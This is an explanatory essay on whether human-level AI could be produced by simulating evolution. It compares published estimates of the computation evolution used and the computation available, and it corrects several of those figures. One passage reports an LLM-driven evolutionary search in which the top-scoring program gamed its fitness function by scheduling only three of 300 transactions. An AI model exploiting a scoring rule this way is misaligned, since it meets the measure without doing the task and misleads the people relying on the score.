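# Evolving human-level AI by brute force: the computing power needed, the computing power available, and how far reasoning can replace it

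## The argument from evolution and the three quantities it depends on

Biological evolution produced human intelligence through variation and selection, without a designer or foresight. Some philosophers and computer scientists take this as evidence that people can build human-level AI, meaning systems that match or exceed human performance in virtually all cognitive domains. In one version of the idea, people would run something like evolution on computers, with programs in place of animals, until intelligent programs appeared. This search would be largely brute force, testing enormous numbers of candidates with little knowledge of which will work, so whether anyone could carry it out depends on how much computation it takes and how much people can buy.

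The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early argument of this kind in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976). He argued that because evolution had produced several intelligent animals independently, engineers should expect to do the same soon, just as birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible long before people flew. He thought AI needed far more processing power and that good theory would follow, as good aerodynamics had followed the first engines with enough power for their weight. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, disagreed in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). McCarthy wrote that even a billion times the computing power of the day might not be enough with the ideas then current, while the computers of 1976 might already be enough if somebody programmed them well. He allowed that the shortest path might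 include the million-fold increase that Moravec wanted. They disagreed about how far ideas can replace computation, and the question remains unsettled.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if it did, then people can produce AI before long, which he defined as within centuries. The reasoning behind the second premise is that evolution had no intelligence to guide it, so people who use theirs should succeed much faster. Chalmers listed ways to resist the argument, among them that evolution may have needed an enormous amount of luck, or a history too complex for anyone to duplicate. He also considered other routes to AI, including brain emulation and machine learning, though in a talk that The New Atlantis covered he called simulated evolution the most plausible way to a self-amplifying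 intelligence.

### Two arguments with different premises

Whether engineers have to imitate evolution makes a large difference to what the argument must prove. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, therefore set out two arguments. The one that concerns computing power is their "argument from evolutionary algorithms", which runs, in paraphrase:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
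2. If so, producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
3. Before long, computers will be fast enough to apply, within a human timescale, as much cumulative optimisation power as natural selection applied in our evolutionary past.
4. Therefore evolutionary algorithms will, before long, give results comparable to some of evolution's own, including human-level intelligence.

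"Non-hard" means roughly that a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, so that most planets with life would end up with human-level intelligence. The alternative is that Earth was extraordinarily lucky. The fact that humans exist cannot rule this out, because every civilisation that asks the question will find that evolution produced its ancestors. If the second premise is false, the computers would have to replay evolution on a vast number of simulated planets, which would take correspondingly more computing power.

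Their other argument, the "argument from problem difficulty", keeps the first two premises but doesn't require anyone to simulate evolution. It holds that if intelligence was non-hard for a blind process, then it is not extremely difficult for engineers, whatever method they use, and they will probably manage it before too long. The weakness is in the step from evolution to engineers, which needs evidence about how good engineers are at finding new methods. Evolution doesn't provide that evidence. Shulman and Bostrom noted that someone who is confident enough in the cleverness of AI researchers doesn't need the evolutionary argument at all, since clever researchers could solve even problems that were extremely difficult for evolution.

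The argument from evolutionary algorithms assumes less about what engineers can do. Its third premise depends instead on an amount of computation, which we can at least try to estimate.

### How an evolutionary algorithm works

An evolutionary algorithm is a loop. Eiben and Schoenauer, in *Evolutionary Computing*, a primer on the field, describe it as a kind of generate-and-test method that works on a whole population of candidates at once. A puzzle that Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, use as an illustration makes a good toy case. Take 50 points and join pairs of them with as many lines as possible, without ever forming a triangle or a closed loop of four lines. There are 1,225 pairs of points, and each pair is either joined or not, which gives 2^1225 possible drawings, or about 10^369. No computer will ever go through them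 all. An evolutionary algorithm would proceed like this:

1. Start with a population of, say, 100 random drawings.
2. Vary: copy some of the better drawings and add or remove a line at random (mutation), or mix the lines of two of them (recombination).
3. Test: give each new drawing a score, such as the number of its lines minus a penalty for every triangle and four-line loop. The rule that gives the score is the fitness function.
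4. Select: keep the 100 best drawings, old and new together, and throw out the rest.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the score stops rising or the computing budget runs out.

The best possible drawing, known as the Hoffman–Singleton graph, has 175 lines. The evolutionary search may well never find it. The search can reach a drawing with far fewer lines where adding any line would close a forbidden loop and every small change worsens the score. Such a drawing is called a local optimum, and a population whose members have all become alike is especially prone to getting stuck at one.

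The loop does so much better than going through every drawing mostly because it keeps partial successes. Moravec explained the effect with assemblies of parts. The number of combinations to examine grows exponentially with the number of parts, but if the search can finish one subassembly before it starts the next, the effort grows exponentially only with the size of each stage. Suppose a device has 20 parts and each part could be any of 10 types. Searching in four stages of five parts reduces the number of combinations from up to 10^20 to 4 × 10^5, plus some work to plan how the stages fit together. The result will probably be less efficient than the best design, and the method works only if a half-finished device can be recognisably better than nothing. This condition is the "smooth path" of Shulman and Bostrom's second premise.

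The computation a run needs is roughly the number of candidates times the computation needed to test one. Making a variant usually adds very little. In the toy case, a mutation changes one line, but a naive test of the new drawing checks all 19,600 sets of three points for triangles and all 230,300 sets of four points for loops. Eiben and Schoenauer say that fitness computation makes up 99% of the total in most real-world problems. They give no data for the figure, but there is little doubt that testing takes up most of the computation. In one engineering case, *Energy and Quality of Surrogate-Assisted Search Algorithms* (2025) gives an average of 3.54 seconds for a single test, so a million tests run one after another would take 41 days. The imbalance would be far greater for the evolution of intelligence. Copying a genome with a few changes takes almost no computation, but Shulman and Bostrom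 point out that finding out whether the changes made the creature cleverer plausibly requires simulating its brain development, learning and thinking. This is why estimates of the computation needed to rerun evolution count the activity of nervous systems and not the number of organisms born.

Recent systems are an exception. In AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that Georgiev and colleagues used, a large language model writes the variants, which are computer programs. One call to the model usually takes vastly more computing than adding a line to a drawing or scoring the result. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *FrugalEvo*, say that the language model often accounts for the largest part of the search cost in this kind of work, and *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) puts a single proposal at 16,000 to 39,000 tokens (word fragments that the model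 reads or writes). But the model's proposals are informed, and Georgiev and colleagues say that they can often explore thousands or even millions of times fewer candidates than an ordinary local search would. Where tests take very little computing, however, trying many more candidates can still work better, so for such problems they have the model write search programs, each of which then runs through millions of candidates by itself.

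Selection favors whatever the fitness function rewards, no matter how the variants are produced. One task in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* was to schedule 300 transactions, and the highest-scoring program achieved five times the baseline score by scheduling only three of them. A fitness function for general intelligence would have to be much harder to exploit, which may add to the computation needed.

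### Units, and two meanings of Moore's law

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with decimal places. FLOP measures the total amount of computation, and FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second) measures its rate. The total is the rate multiplied by the running time, so a computer that performs 10^15 FLOP/s for a year (about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds) performs about 3 × 10^22 FLOP.

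The literature does not distinguish carefully between the rate of computation and the total. Many authors write "FLOPS" for the rate, and others write "FLOPs" for the total. Shulman and Bostrom give the computing power needed to rerun evolution as the rate that would finish the job in one year. Reading their figure as a total makes it too low by a factor of about 30 million, the number of seconds in a year.

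An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so that factor of 30 million is about 7.5 orders of magnitude. This is its base-10 logarithm, so when factors are multiplied, their orders of magnitude are added. A factor of two is about 0.3 orders of magnitude, a factor of three is about 0.5, and a factor of a thousand is 3. The toy puzzle shows that a moment's thought can produce a method that saves several orders of magnitude. After a mutation adds one line to a drawing that had no forbidden loops, any new forbidden loop must run through that line, so there is no need to check every set of points again. If each point has about seven neighbours, finding these loops takes 56 comparisons instead of some 250,000, a saving of about 3.6 orders of magnitude.

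Moore's law, in the strict sense, is the observation by Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In the loose sense people use the name for the growth of computing power in general, often for price-performance, the computing power that an inflation-adjusted dollar buys. The two need not move together. A chip with twice the transistors can cost more than its predecessor, and a designer can make a chip faster at particular kinds of arithmetic without adding any transistors at all. Arguments about rerunning evolution nearly always need the loose sense, since the question is what someone could afford to run, but the loose sense has no fixed rate. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, had computing power doubling every two years from the 1950s to the 1970s, every 18 months in the 1980s, and every year by the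 time he wrote. Over a long projection these differences grow very large:

| Doubling time | Years per order of magnitude | Orders of magnitude in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3 | 15 |
| 18 months | 5.0 | 10 |
| 2 years | 6.6 | 7.5 |

### The calculation

With everything in powers of ten, the third premise comes down to a subtraction:

shortfall = computation needed − savings from better methods − computation available

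The computation needed is the amount required to repeat the relevant part of evolution by straightforward simulation. The savings are the orders of magnitude that engineers can remove from this amount because they know things that evolution did not. For example, computers can run on mains electricity, so engineers can skip the evolution of cell metabolism. The computation available is the speed of the machines multiplied by the length of the run, and it grows from year to year. A shortfall of zero or less means hardware is no longer the obstacle.

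In an invented example, the job needs 10^20 FLOP, better methods reduce that by four orders of magnitude, and the available machines can deliver 10^13 FLOP. The shortfall is then 20 − 4 − 13 = 3 orders of magnitude, a factor of a thousand. If computing power doubles every two years, growth alone would close the gap in about 20 years. Reducing the requirement by two more orders of magnitude would cut the wait to less than seven years.

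It is easy to count a saving twice. For example, an estimate that covers only nervous systems already leaves out the evolution of metabolism, so subtracting metabolism from it would make the estimate too low. A savings figure is therefore meaningful only for the specific estimate it reduces.

The error bars will look absurdly wide to readers from almost any other field, because the computation needed is a product of several quantities that nobody has measured well, such as the number of animals alive at a typical moment in the past, the size of their brains and the arithmetic needed to simulate one neuron. When factors multiply, their errors in orders of magnitude add. Suppose the computation needed is uncertain by four orders of magnitude either way, the savings by five and the computation available by one. The combined error is about 6.5 orders of magnitude if the errors are independent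 (the square root of 16 + 25 + 1), and 10 if they all point the same way.

Whether an error of that size matters depends on the shortfall and on the deadline. If the estimated shortfall is 20 orders of magnitude, an error of 6.5 still leaves at least 13.5, and one can say with some confidence that the hardware will not be there soon. If the estimate is three, the true shortfall could be above nine, or the machines could already be more than sufficient. A doubling every two years adds 15 orders of magnitude in a century, if it lasts that long. Someone who claims only, with Chalmers, that AI will arrive within centuries can therefore be wrong by several orders of magnitude and still be right about the arrival, but an error of three would decide whether a claim about the next 20 years is correct.

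The three quantities differ in how uncertain they are. People can look up what computers cost and how fast they run, and they can at least count insects. But Shulman and Bostrom wrote that, for all anyone knew, the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

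## Estimating the computation done by nervous systems during evolution

The usual formula for the computation that nervous systems have done since the first ones appeared is:

total computation = neurons alive at a typical moment × FLOP/s to simulate one neuron × seconds of evolution

The estimate depends on how many animals are alive at any moment, not on how many ever lived or how long each one lived. If a pond always holds a thousand worms, simulating their nervous systems for a year takes the same computation whether each worm lives for a week or for the whole year. The estimate also depends heavily on which organisms one counts and how much detail the simulation needs.

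### First life or first neurons

Life on Earth is nearly four billion years old, and for most of that time it consisted of single cells. Shulman and Bostrom put the number of prokaryotes (simple cells such as bacteria) alive today at 4 to 6 × 10^30, and the number of insects at 10^19. They also cite Eric Baum's very rough 2004 estimate that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have existed on Earth. Baum was arguing that evolution cannot have worked by trying every possible genome, and his estimate is precise enough for that argument. DNA has four letters, so a stretch of only 67 letters has more than 10^40 possible versions, and the human genome has about three billion letters.

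*An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere* offers one way to put a figure on the computation that creatures represent, which a count of them doesn't measure. Cells use a gene by first transcribing it, or copying its letters one at a time into RNA. If cells were transcribing all the DNA on Earth at once, at 30 letters per second, they would perform about 10^39 of these operations every second, or about 10^56 over the history of life. That is 15 orders of magnitude above the best-known estimate for nervous systems, 10^41 FLOP. Copying a letter is not a floating-point operation, and much of the DNA is idle at any moment (even actively growing *E. coli* bacteria transcribe only about a quarter of their genes), but the correction for these differences would have to be enormous to close the gap.

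The argument for starting with neurons, which Shulman and Bostrom credit to Shane Legg, is that the insights AI researchers need are probably in the structure of nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old. Baum thought that some of the relevant developments came earlier, because the organisation of the genome is a valuable representation for an evolutionary search. For example, a single mutation can often change the size of a body part and still leave a working animal, whereas a random change to a computer program usually breaks it. A count that starts at the first neurons leaves out the work evolution did to find this representation, and so assumes that engineers can devise something about as good. That assumption is plausible, since programmers choose a representation every time they set up an evolutionary algorithm, but Baum's point is a reason to think that the neuron-based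 figures are too low.

If the estimate starts with the first neurons, the exact date they appeared hardly matters. Shulman and Bostrom use a round billion years (3.15 × 10^16 seconds), which they say is longer than nervous systems have existed. If the first neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, the figure is 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, which is 0.2 orders of magnitude lower. That difference is far smaller than the error in any other input.

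### Counting animals and their neurons

Shulman and Bostrom start their count with insects, which dominate land animal life by weight. A honeybee has just under a million neurons in its brain, an ant about 250,000 and a fruit fly about 100,000. Most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand. To err on the high side, they assume that each of the 10^19 insects has as many neurons as a fruit fly, which makes 10^24 neurons. They then multiply by ten to include birds, reptiles, mammals and small marine crustaceans, for a total of 10^25. Before farming, there were fewer than 10^7 humans with fewer than 10^11 neurons each, so humans contributed fewer than 10^18 neurons, or less than one ten-millionth of the total.

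We can check this count against the food supply. A fruit fly burns a few joules a day, so 10^19 fruit flies would burn roughly 10,000 exajoules a year (an exajoule is 10^18 joules). Winfield's *Estimating the Energy Cost of (Artificial) Evolution* puts the energy captured by photosynthesis, on land and sea together, at only about 3,000 exajoules a year, which could not feed that many fruit flies. The average insect must therefore be much smaller than a fruit fly, and presumably it has fewer neurons too. If insects average 3,000 neurons each, they have 3 × 10^22 between them. Shulman and Bostrom's total may well be 10 to 100 times too high, and they intended any error to be in that direction.

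Whether all these animals should count is also debatable, since most of them were never our ancestors. Winfield, a roboticist, estimated the energy evolution would have used if only our direct ancestors counted, from single cells through fish and early mammals to hominids. For each stage, he multiplied an animal's energy use up to the age of reproduction by the number of generations and the population, which he took to be 1,000 for hominids and 10,000 for early mammals. He got about 8,000 exajoules, but every row of his table is ten times too large, and his inputs give about 800. His upper bound was all the energy that photosynthesis has ever captured, 5.7 × 10^12 exajoules, which is nearly ten orders of magnitude above the corrected lower bound.

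Winfield thinks the right count lies somewhere between our ancestors alone and all animals, but that nobody can know where. Our ancestors ate other species, fled from them and competed with them, and those species evolved in response. Without them, our ancestors would not have had much to adapt to. But it seems unlikely that human intelligence needed every nematode in the sea bed, so counting all animals gives something like an upper bound on the neural computation required.

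### How much computation a neuron needs

Models of neurons vary widely in detail. In an integrate-and-fire model, the neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the sum reaches a threshold. The Hodgkin–Huxley model reproduces the electrical behaviour of the cell membrane with differential equations. A multicompartmental model divides the cell into many pieces and solves equations for each.

Izhikevich (2004) ranked such models by the number of operations needed to simulate one millisecond of a neuron's activity. The blog post *Simple Model of Spiking Neurons* lists his results as 5 for integrate-and-fire, 13 for a model of his own and 1,200 for Hodgkin–Huxley. It labels them "FLOPS", but they are operations per millisecond, equivalent to 5,000, 13,000 and 1.2 million per second. Shulman and Bostrom use a rounder 1,000 per second for extremely simple models and the same 1.2 million for Hodgkin–Huxley.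 They add three or four orders of magnitude for a multicompartmental model, and subtract two or three from the simple figure for higher-level models that treat groups of neurons as units.

The right model depends on what the simulation is for. A biologist who wants to know how a drug affects a cell may need a multicompartmental model. For rerunning evolution, the simulated brain only has to be as clever as the real one, and there is no particular reason to think that this requires simulating every ion channel. Joe Carlsmith applied this standard to the human brain in a study for Open Philanthropy. After consulting more than 30 experts, he concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does. With about 85 billion neurons in the brain, that is about 12,000 FLOP/s per neuron, close to the simple models. This figure is very uncertain, and the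 estimates that Carlsmith surveyed run from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

### Shulman and Bostrom's calculation

Shulman and Bostrom ask how fast a computer would have to be to simulate 10^25 neurons through a billion years of evolution in a single year. It has to run a billion times faster than life, so the required speed is:

10^25 neurons × FLOP/s per neuron × 10^9

The table gives the result for each kind of model. The last column converts the speed into a total for the one-year run.

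| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed needed (FLOP/s) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons as units | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Very simple | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Multicompartmental | about 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom published a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s, or about 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP in total. The top of the range agrees with their inputs. The bottom is three orders of magnitude too low, because the least demanding model they mention takes 1 FLOP/s per neuron, which gives 10^34 FLOP/s. They don't show how they got 10^31. Subtracting the three orders of magnitude for higher-level models twice would give that figure, as would assuming 1,000 neurons per insect and leaving out the other animals, but neither matches what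 they wrote. Their range should therefore start at 10^34 FLOP/s, or 3 × 10^41 FLOP in total.

The mistake makes little difference to their conclusion that the computation was far out of reach in 2012. It matters more to someone who quotes the low end as the optimistic case, since a thousandfold increase in computing power takes about 20 years under Moore's law.

The corrected range still spans ten orders of magnitude, all from the choice of neuron model. Shulman and Bostrom allow no uncertainty for the number of neurons, which could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred, so the range should extend lower. The top of the range is implausible as a requirement for intelligence. If a neuron needed 10^10 FLOP/s, a human brain would need nearly 10^21 FLOP/s, a million times Carlsmith's figure.

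### Cotra's calculation

Ajeya Cotra made the other well-known estimate in 2020, as part of a forecast of when people could afford to train AI systems with an impact like that of the Industrial Revolution. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, describes it as one of several "anchors", which are amounts of biological computation that she used as guides to the training an AI system might need. Her evolution anchor is a product of three numbers:

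10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal = 10^41 FLOP

The animal is a nematode, a tiny worm that lives in soil and sediment. Biologists estimate that between 10^20 and 10^22 nematodes are alive, and Cotra used the middle value, 10^21. The best-studied species, *C. elegans*, has about 7,500 synapses (connections between neurons), and she assumed that each worm performs about 10,000 FLOP/s. This gives a total of about 10^25 FLOP/s for all nematodes.

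Cotra treated the nematode as the average animal because the number of tiny animals probably stayed much the same throughout evolution, while large-brained humans were rare for nearly all of it. Even today, by her estimate, seven billion humans at 10^15 FLOP/s each perform 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, about the same as all nematodes combined.

Cotra wrote that she had not investigated these inputs very thoroughly. She dated the first neurons to about 600 million years ago, which is closer to 2 × 10^16 seconds than to 10^16. She acknowledged that for animals with only a few neurons, simulating their DNA might take more computation than simulating their nervous systems. The largest omission is probably insects, which are much rarer than nematodes but have much bigger brains. A fruit fly has roughly 10^8 synapses. At 1 FLOP/s per synapse, 10^19 fruit flies would perform 10^27 FLOP/s, a hundred times as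 much as Cotra's nematodes, but there isn't enough food for that many fruit flies. If a typical insect has 3,000 neurons with 300 synapses each, insects match the nematodes and double the total. Insects have also existed for only part of the period. Including them would put Cotra's estimate between 2 × 10^41 and 10^43 FLOP.

### Why the two calculations differ

Cotra's result is close to the corrected low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, but this is a coincidence. *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so 10^21 nematodes have about 3 × 10^23 neurons. At 10,000 FLOP/s per worm, each neuron accounts for about 33 FLOP/s. The table compares these figures with Shulman and Bostrom's for very simple neurons.

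| | Shulman and Bostrom | Cotra | Difference in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons alive | 10^25 | 3 × 10^23 | 1.5 |
| FLOP/s per neuron | 1,000 | 33 | 1.5 |
| Seconds | 3 × 10^16 | 10^16 | 0.5 |
| Total FLOP | 3 × 10^44 | 10^41 | 3.5 |

At the low end, Shulman and Bostrom estimate 33 times as many neurons as Cotra but 1/33 as much computation per neuron, so the two differences cancel.

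The disagreement about how much computation a neuron needs mostly disappears if we count synapses. A nematode's neurons have about 20 synapses each, a fruit fly's about 1,000 and a human's between 1,000 and 12,000. Cotra's figure for the nematode comes to 1 or 2 FLOP/s per synapse, and Carlsmith's for the human brain comes to 1 to 10. At 1 FLOP/s per synapse, a fruit-fly neuron would need 1,000 FLOP/s, which is what Shulman and Bostrom assume for a very simple model. So a fly neuron needs more computation than a worm neuron because it has more connections, and we don't need to choose between 33 and 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron. The remaining disagreement is about how many animals there are and how big their brains are, which biologists could narrow down.

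For a new estimate, it is safer to multiply the number of synapses by about 1 FLOP/s than to multiply the number of neurons by a fixed number of FLOP/s, because the average neuron in the animal kingdom is not much like the neuron a modeller had in mind. Shulman and Bostrom remarked in passing that humans have a high number of synapses per neuron, but they didn't adjust the calculation for it.

### Checking the estimates against energy

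Computation takes energy, and the Earth's energy supply is much better known than its population of worms. Ege Erdil therefore suggested treating the whole planet as a computer with an energy budget. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, describe his calculation and extend it. The basic step, which their spreadsheet *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution* sets out, is a division:

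FLOP = energy available (joules) ÷ energy needed for one FLOP (joules)

For the energy of one operation, Erdil began with Landauer's principle, a physical limit on how efficient any ordinary computer can be. Erasing one bit of information takes at least k × T × ln 2 joules, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. The Earth's energy budget is about 4 × 10^24 joules a year. At 3 kelvins, roughly the temperature of outer space, erasing a bit takes 3 × 10^-23 joules, so the budget would pay for about 10^47 erasures a year. Erdil then made four deductions:

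- The surface of the Earth is at about 300 kelvins, which makes each erasure a hundred times more expensive (2 orders of magnitude).
- A FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures (2 to 3 orders).
- Real physical systems work far above the Landauer limit (4 to 5 orders).
- Most of the Earth's energy does nothing for evolution (2 to 3 orders).

The deductions add up to between 10 and 13 orders of magnitude. Erdil settled on 11, which leaves 10^36 FLOP a year and 10^45 FLOP over a billion years. The billion-year total would be 10^46 FLOP with the smallest deductions and 10^43 with the largest. The energy budget is reliable, but the estimate depends mostly on the deductions, which are rough guesses except for the one for temperature.

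Ahuja and Schmidt replace these guesses with a measured system, the human being. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts performs 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. Counting the energy used by the whole body, about 100 watts, lowers this to 10^13 FLOP per joule. Much sunlight never reaches the ground, and humans surely turn energy into computation more efficiently than the average joule of sunlight does, so multiplying all the sunlight by the human efficiency should give an upper bound. Ahuja and Schmidt report 6 × 10^40 FLOP at the brain's efficiency and 2 × 10^40 at the body's. Both are slightly below Cotra's 10^41, so Ahuja and Schmidt suggest lowering the estimate accordingly.

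These two figures are almost certainly wrong. A billion years at 4 × 10^24 joules a year is 4 × 10^33 joules, which at 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule makes 2 × 10^47 FLOP, more than a million times what they report. They probably left out the conversion from years to seconds. Their result for the pure Landauer limit, 6.19 × 10^46, is almost exactly what you get by multiplying the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth, 1.73 × 10^17 watts, by 10^9 and dividing by the Landauer energy at about 20 °C. A watt is a joule per second and the 10^9 is in years, so that calculation is missing a factor of 3.15 × 10^7, the number of seconds in a year. Including it raises their bounds to about 2 × 10^48 FLOP for the brain and 5 × 10^47 for the body. When Ahuja and Schmidt posted a summary of the work, they warned that it was a draft and might not be fully fact-checked.

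The corrected bounds are roughly seven orders of magnitude above Cotra's estimate, so they give no reason to lower it. They are also very loose, because they are based on sunlight and animals live on only the part of it that plants capture. Winfield's figures for photosynthesis are 1,500 exajoules a year before plants spread over the land some 390 million years ago and 3,000 a year since. Over the 600 million years since the first neurons, that adds up to about 1.5 × 10^30 joules, enough for 1.5 × 10^43 FLOP at the efficiency of the human body.

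This ceiling is much more useful, though still generous, since it assumes that animals eat everything that grows and that they all compute as efficiently as humans do. A fruit fly with 10^8 synapses performs perhaps 3 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, about a third of what a human does. Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP is well below the ceiling, and so is a version with a realistic number of insects. Shulman and Bostrom's figure for very simple neurons, 3 × 10^44 FLOP, is about 20 times the ceiling because it assumes more fruit flies than the available food could support. However, the ceiling is only as reliable as Carlsmith's estimate for the brain. If a simulation needed the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a human brain would take 10^17 FLOP/s, and the ceiling would be a hundred times higher.

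### How much the agreement is worth

Before the correction, an estimate based on a count of worms and one based on sunlight agreed to within a factor of five. The agreement came from a missing unit conversion, though readers could easily have taken it as strong confirmation. Researchers check a result less carefully when it matches their expectations, so this kind of agreement can make an error harder to find.

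Even without errors, these methods are less independent than they look. Cotra's nematodes and the human-efficiency conversions all depend on how many FLOP/s it takes to match a brain. If the true figure is a thousand times higher than Carlsmith's, the computation per synapse is too, and the nematode estimate and the energy ceiling should both be a thousand times higher. The current estimates would then both be too low, even though they agree with each other. Carlsmith's figure also overlaps somewhat with Erdil's method, because one of the four approaches that Open Philanthropy lists for estimating the brain's computation uses the brain's energy budget and Landauer's principle to set an upper limit.

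All the neuron-based estimates also assume that today's animal populations are a fair guide to those of the last several hundred million years, and that nervous activity is the right thing to count. Ahuja and Schmidt themselves call the conversion of evolution into FLOP "very weird" and leave open whether it makes sense. The upper bound from photosynthesis can't confirm any estimate below it, since it is as compatible with 10^35 FLOP as with 10^41.

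Better evidence would need a method that doesn't rely on the brain figure. For example, if a simulated nematode behaved and learned like a live one, the computation it used would directly test the amount assumed per synapse. Better censuses of small animals would improve the other factor in the estimate, the number of animals.

For now, 10^41 FLOP is a reasonable working figure for the nervous activity of all animals since the first neurons. The most likely corrections, including insects and using a longer timescale, would raise it by up to two orders of magnitude. An error in the computation assumed per synapse could change it by more than that in either direction, and counting only our ancestors would reduce it drastically. The corrected column in the table below fixes arithmetic errors but keeps the original assumptions. The rows based on Winfield's energy figures convert them to FLOP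 using the efficiency of the human body, a conversion Winfield did not make. None of the totals includes the computation needed to simulate bodies and surroundings.

| Method | Published total (FLOP) | Corrected or derived total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron count, all neuron models (Shulman and Bostrom) | 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 | 3 × 10^41 to 4 × 10^51 |
| Neuron count, very simple model (Shulman and Bostrom) | none | 3 × 10^44 |
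| Nematode count (Cotra) | 10^41 | 2 × 10^41 with 600 million years |
| Sunlight, Landauer limit with deductions (Erdil) | 10^45 | 10^43 to 10^46 |
| Sunlight at the brain's efficiency (Ahuja and Schmidt) | 6 × 10^40 | 2 × 10^48 |
| Sunlight at the body's efficiency (Ahuja and Schmidt) | 2 × 10^40 | 5 × 10^47 |
| Photosynthesis since the first neurons (energy from Winfield) | none | 1.5 × 10^43 |
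| Direct ancestors only (energy from Winfield) | none | 8 × 10^33 |

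## Adjusting the estimate for the environment and for luck

The working figure of 10^41 FLOP covers only the nervous systems of animals. A computer rerunning evolution would also have to simulate an environment, whereas real animals lived in the physical world. Earth may also have been luckier than most planets, in which case a single rerun would probably fail. Either consideration can raise the estimate, but by how much is disputed.

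### The world that evolution had for free

Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objected that nobody can work out what a neuron does without knowing what it responds to. A rerun of evolution has to keep track of the world around the brains, just as a computer running the Go-playing program AlphaGo has to keep track of the board as well as its neural network. The objection matters most to people who treat the evolution estimate as an upper bound. Sempere had found the bound persuasive because he accepted that literally rerunning evolution would probably produce something as intelligent as humans. This reasoning is much weaker if the estimate leaves out part of what evolution used.

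Jennifer Lin raised a similar objection in a review that Ahuja and Schmidt summarise. She listed three things that a rerun needs besides neural activity:

- an environment as complex as the Earth was over the course of evolution
- a space of possible brain designs as large as the one evolution searched, including designs with feedback loops and wiring that changes during life
- simulated bodies, with senses and limbs, that connect the brains to the environment

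Given the state of virtual reality, Lin did not expect the simulation itself to hold up progress. She thought it could take a significant share of the total computation but did not estimate how much.

Sempere put the computer game Minecraft at about 500 billion FLOP/s, the combined top speed of the processor and graphics card recommended for players. For a more realistic world, he pointed to a £1.2 billion supercomputer for simulating the atmosphere, which runs at 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Cotra's figure for the nematodes is 10^25 FLOP/s, so even if the supercomputer needed a full second for every simulated second, it would add less than a hundred-millionth to the total.

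Ahuja and Schmidt converted examples of this kind into totals for the whole of evolution and got 5 × 10^27 FLOP for Minecraft and at least 4 × 10^29 for the atmosphere. The atmospheric figure is about a hundred times too high for the simulation they cite, because they assumed that the computer ran it no faster than real time. The computer actually simulated a day in 25 minutes, using 4 × 10^16 FLOP, or about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per simulated second, the same as Minecraft.

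So Sempere's examples, taken literally, don't change the estimate. But animals couldn't evolve in either of them. A weather model has no soil for a worm to burrow in, and the Minecraft figure is for one player's computer, while Cotra's estimate includes 10^21 worms.

### How much there is to spend on surroundings

Simulating the environment could take 4 × 10^24 FLOP per simulated second without changing the estimate much. If the neurons take 10^25, this would raise the total by 40%, which is small compared with errors of several orders of magnitude. The Earth has a surface of about 5 × 10^14 square metres, so each square metre would get nearly 10^10 FLOP/s. A plot ten metres by ten would get 8 × 10^11 FLOP/s, which is more than enough to run Minecraft. Programmers could get more detail from the same computing power by using a smaller planet, or by computing in detail only where there are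 animals. They would also have to handle whatever moves between plots, and keep the world consistent when an animal returns to a place that had not been simulated in detail.

Each plot contains 200 million nematodes, so the budget allows about 4,000 FLOP/s to simulate each worm's surroundings, less than half of what its nervous system takes. That has to cover the grains of soil, the film of water and the traces of chemicals that the worm follows to food. If each worm's surroundings took as much computing as running Minecraft for one player, simulating them would take 50 million times as much as simulating the neurons. The table gives the computing needed for several possible environments, assuming a run of Cotra's 10^16 seconds.

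| Simulated world | FLOP per simulated second | Total for the run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| One Minecraft world | 5 × 10^11 | 5 × 10^27 |
| One global weather model | 5 × 10^11 | 5 × 10^27 |
| Minecraft hardware for every 100 square metres | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^40 |
| Neurons only (Cotra), for comparison | 10^25 | 10^41 |
| Minecraft hardware for every nematode | 5 × 10^32 | 5 × 10^48 |
| Every atom, at 1 FLOP/s each | 10^44 | 10^60 |

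Nematodes supply all of the computation in Cotra's estimate. If worms matter little for human intelligence and only large animals need detailed surroundings, an estimate that leaves out the worms' soil should also leave out their neurons, which shrinks the budget for surroundings. Without that reduction, ten billion human-sized animals would get 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s each, enough for something close to photorealistic graphics.

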